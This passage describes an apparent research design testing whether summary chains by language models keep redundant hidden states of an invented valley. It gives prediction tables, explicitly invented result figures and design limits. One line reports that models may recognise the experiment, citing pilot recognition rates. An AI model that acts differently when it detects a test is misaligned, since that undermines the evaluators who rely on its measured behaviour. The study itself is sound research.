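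The last two measurements use forecasts of the next day's events. In the first, a reader forecasts separately from the summary, the full report and the guide alone, and comparing the forecasts shows whether the summary is sufficient for this purpose. In the second, the experimenter decodes each hidden state from the model's activations while the model reads the report, swaps the state for its opposite, and checks whether the model's own forecast changes accordingly. If it does, but the state is missing from the summary, the summary has left out something the model uses.

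### What each explanation predicts

| Result | Redundancy | Prior | Instruction | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four traces, compared with four descriptions of one trace | Four traces survive better | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Unexpected values | Survive as well as expected ones | Change to expected ones | Survive if relevant to the prompt | Survive if human writers would find them newsworthy |
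| Reversed rules | The same states survive | Summaries return to ordinary rules | The same states survive | States that writers usually report survive |
| Change of purpose or length | Order of loss stays the same | Chains end in the same place | Order of loss changes | Order of loss changes little |
| Late summaries of different days | Stay distinct | Become alike | Stay distinct if there is room | Share a structure but differ in detail |
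| Two models taught by different writers | Keep the same states | May keep different states | Keep the same states under the same prompt | Keep different states |

No single row is enough to separate the explanations. For example, redundancy and instruction both predict that models taught by different writers will agree, but only instruction predicts that the order in which details are lost will change with the prompt.

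### An invented result

Suppose that after ten steps of the constant chain, with the general instruction and ordinary rules, the summaries of 400 days report the hidden states as follows.

| Kind of state | Correct when the value is expected | Correct when it is unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Four traces, affects tomorrow | 88% | 71% |
| Four traces, no effect | 76% | 55% |
| One trace, affects tomorrow | 57% | 31% |
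| One trace, no effect | 44% | 18% |

On average, states with four traces score 35 points higher than those with one. Having the expected value adds 22.5 points, and usefulness adds 13.5. Direct summaries of the same length are right about 60 per cent of all states, compared with 55 per cent for the chain, so most of the loss comes from the word limit rather than the repeated steps.

The percentages understate the difference between the top and bottom rows. Suppose that for states in the bottom row, summaries wrongly give the unexpected value 2 per cent of the time when the value is expected, and wrongly give the expected value 26 per cent of the time when it isn't, and that all other failures are omissions. The summaries then carry only 0.07 bits about the state, because many of the correct answers could be guesses. With corresponding error rates of 1 and 9 per cent, the top row's summaries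 carry 0.60 bits. They are right twice as often as the bottom row's when the value is expected, but carry almost nine times as much information.

Redundancy looks like the best explanation so far. But suppose that states with one trace and four descriptions of it are correct 66 per cent of the time. The number of mentions would then account for 28.5 of the 35 points, and separate traces in the world for only 6.5. If we treat the states as independent, the standard error of that 6.5-point difference is about 1.6 points, so the difference would probably not be due to chance.

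Suppose that in the reversed worlds, states with four separate traces are correct 58 per cent of the time and those with four descriptions of one trace 64 per cent, so separate traces no longer have an advantage. This would suggest that the model grouped a high river with a flooded ford because of what it had already learned about rain, and that it couldn't group the reversed signs as well using the guide. The 95 per cent entry test makes simple confusion less likely, but unfamiliar rules may still be harder to apply when the model also has to save words.

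A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that the model learned about rain from a world in which those signs go together. On this view, a learner trained in a reversed world would group the reversed signs instead. Training the small models in reversed worlds can test this. If they still do no better with separate traces than with repeated descriptions, the reply fails for these models, unless they are too weak to learn the grouping.

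Finally, the experimenter lists the four states that each small model is most likely to keep on each day. Two models taught by the same group of writers share 3.3 of their four states on average, while two taught by different groups share 2.3. Models choosing at random would share 2. Most of the agreement beyond chance therefore depends on having the same teachers, which favours the habit explanation.

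Mentioning a forecast in the prompt also raises the benefit of usefulness from 13.5 to 38 points. Together, these results would mean that the chain really was stable and its summaries contained information about the source, but that redundancy in the described world explained little of that stability. The results would have supported the hypothesis much more strongly if separate traces had kept a large advantage under both sets of rules, and if models with different teachers had agreed almost as often as models with the same teachers.

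### Limits of the design

Even if the results clearly favoured the redundancy explanation, much of the hypothesis would remain untested. The programmer supplied the eight states, so the experiment can't show that a concept such as rain would emerge from a description of droplets and air.

The experiment can separate redundancy from usefulness for one task, but not from usefulness in general. A state with four traces always helps to predict those traces, even if it has no effect on what happens tomorrow. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, minds learn redundant information because it is useful for so many predictions.

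Large models interpret the invented valley using concepts they learned from people. Small models trained from scratch avoid this, but they may summarise too badly for their mistakes to be good evidence about larger ones. Large models may also recognise the experiment. In a smaller pilot for *The PIMMUR Principles*, older models did so 51 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the recent ones.

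The internal swaps test only those states the experimenter thought to look for. A model might represent the valley in terms of some other variable, such as its total amount of water, and neither the list of questions nor the swaps would reveal this.

Finally, the program builds the redundancy into the valley, so the experiment can't show how much of the real world can be summarised in this way.
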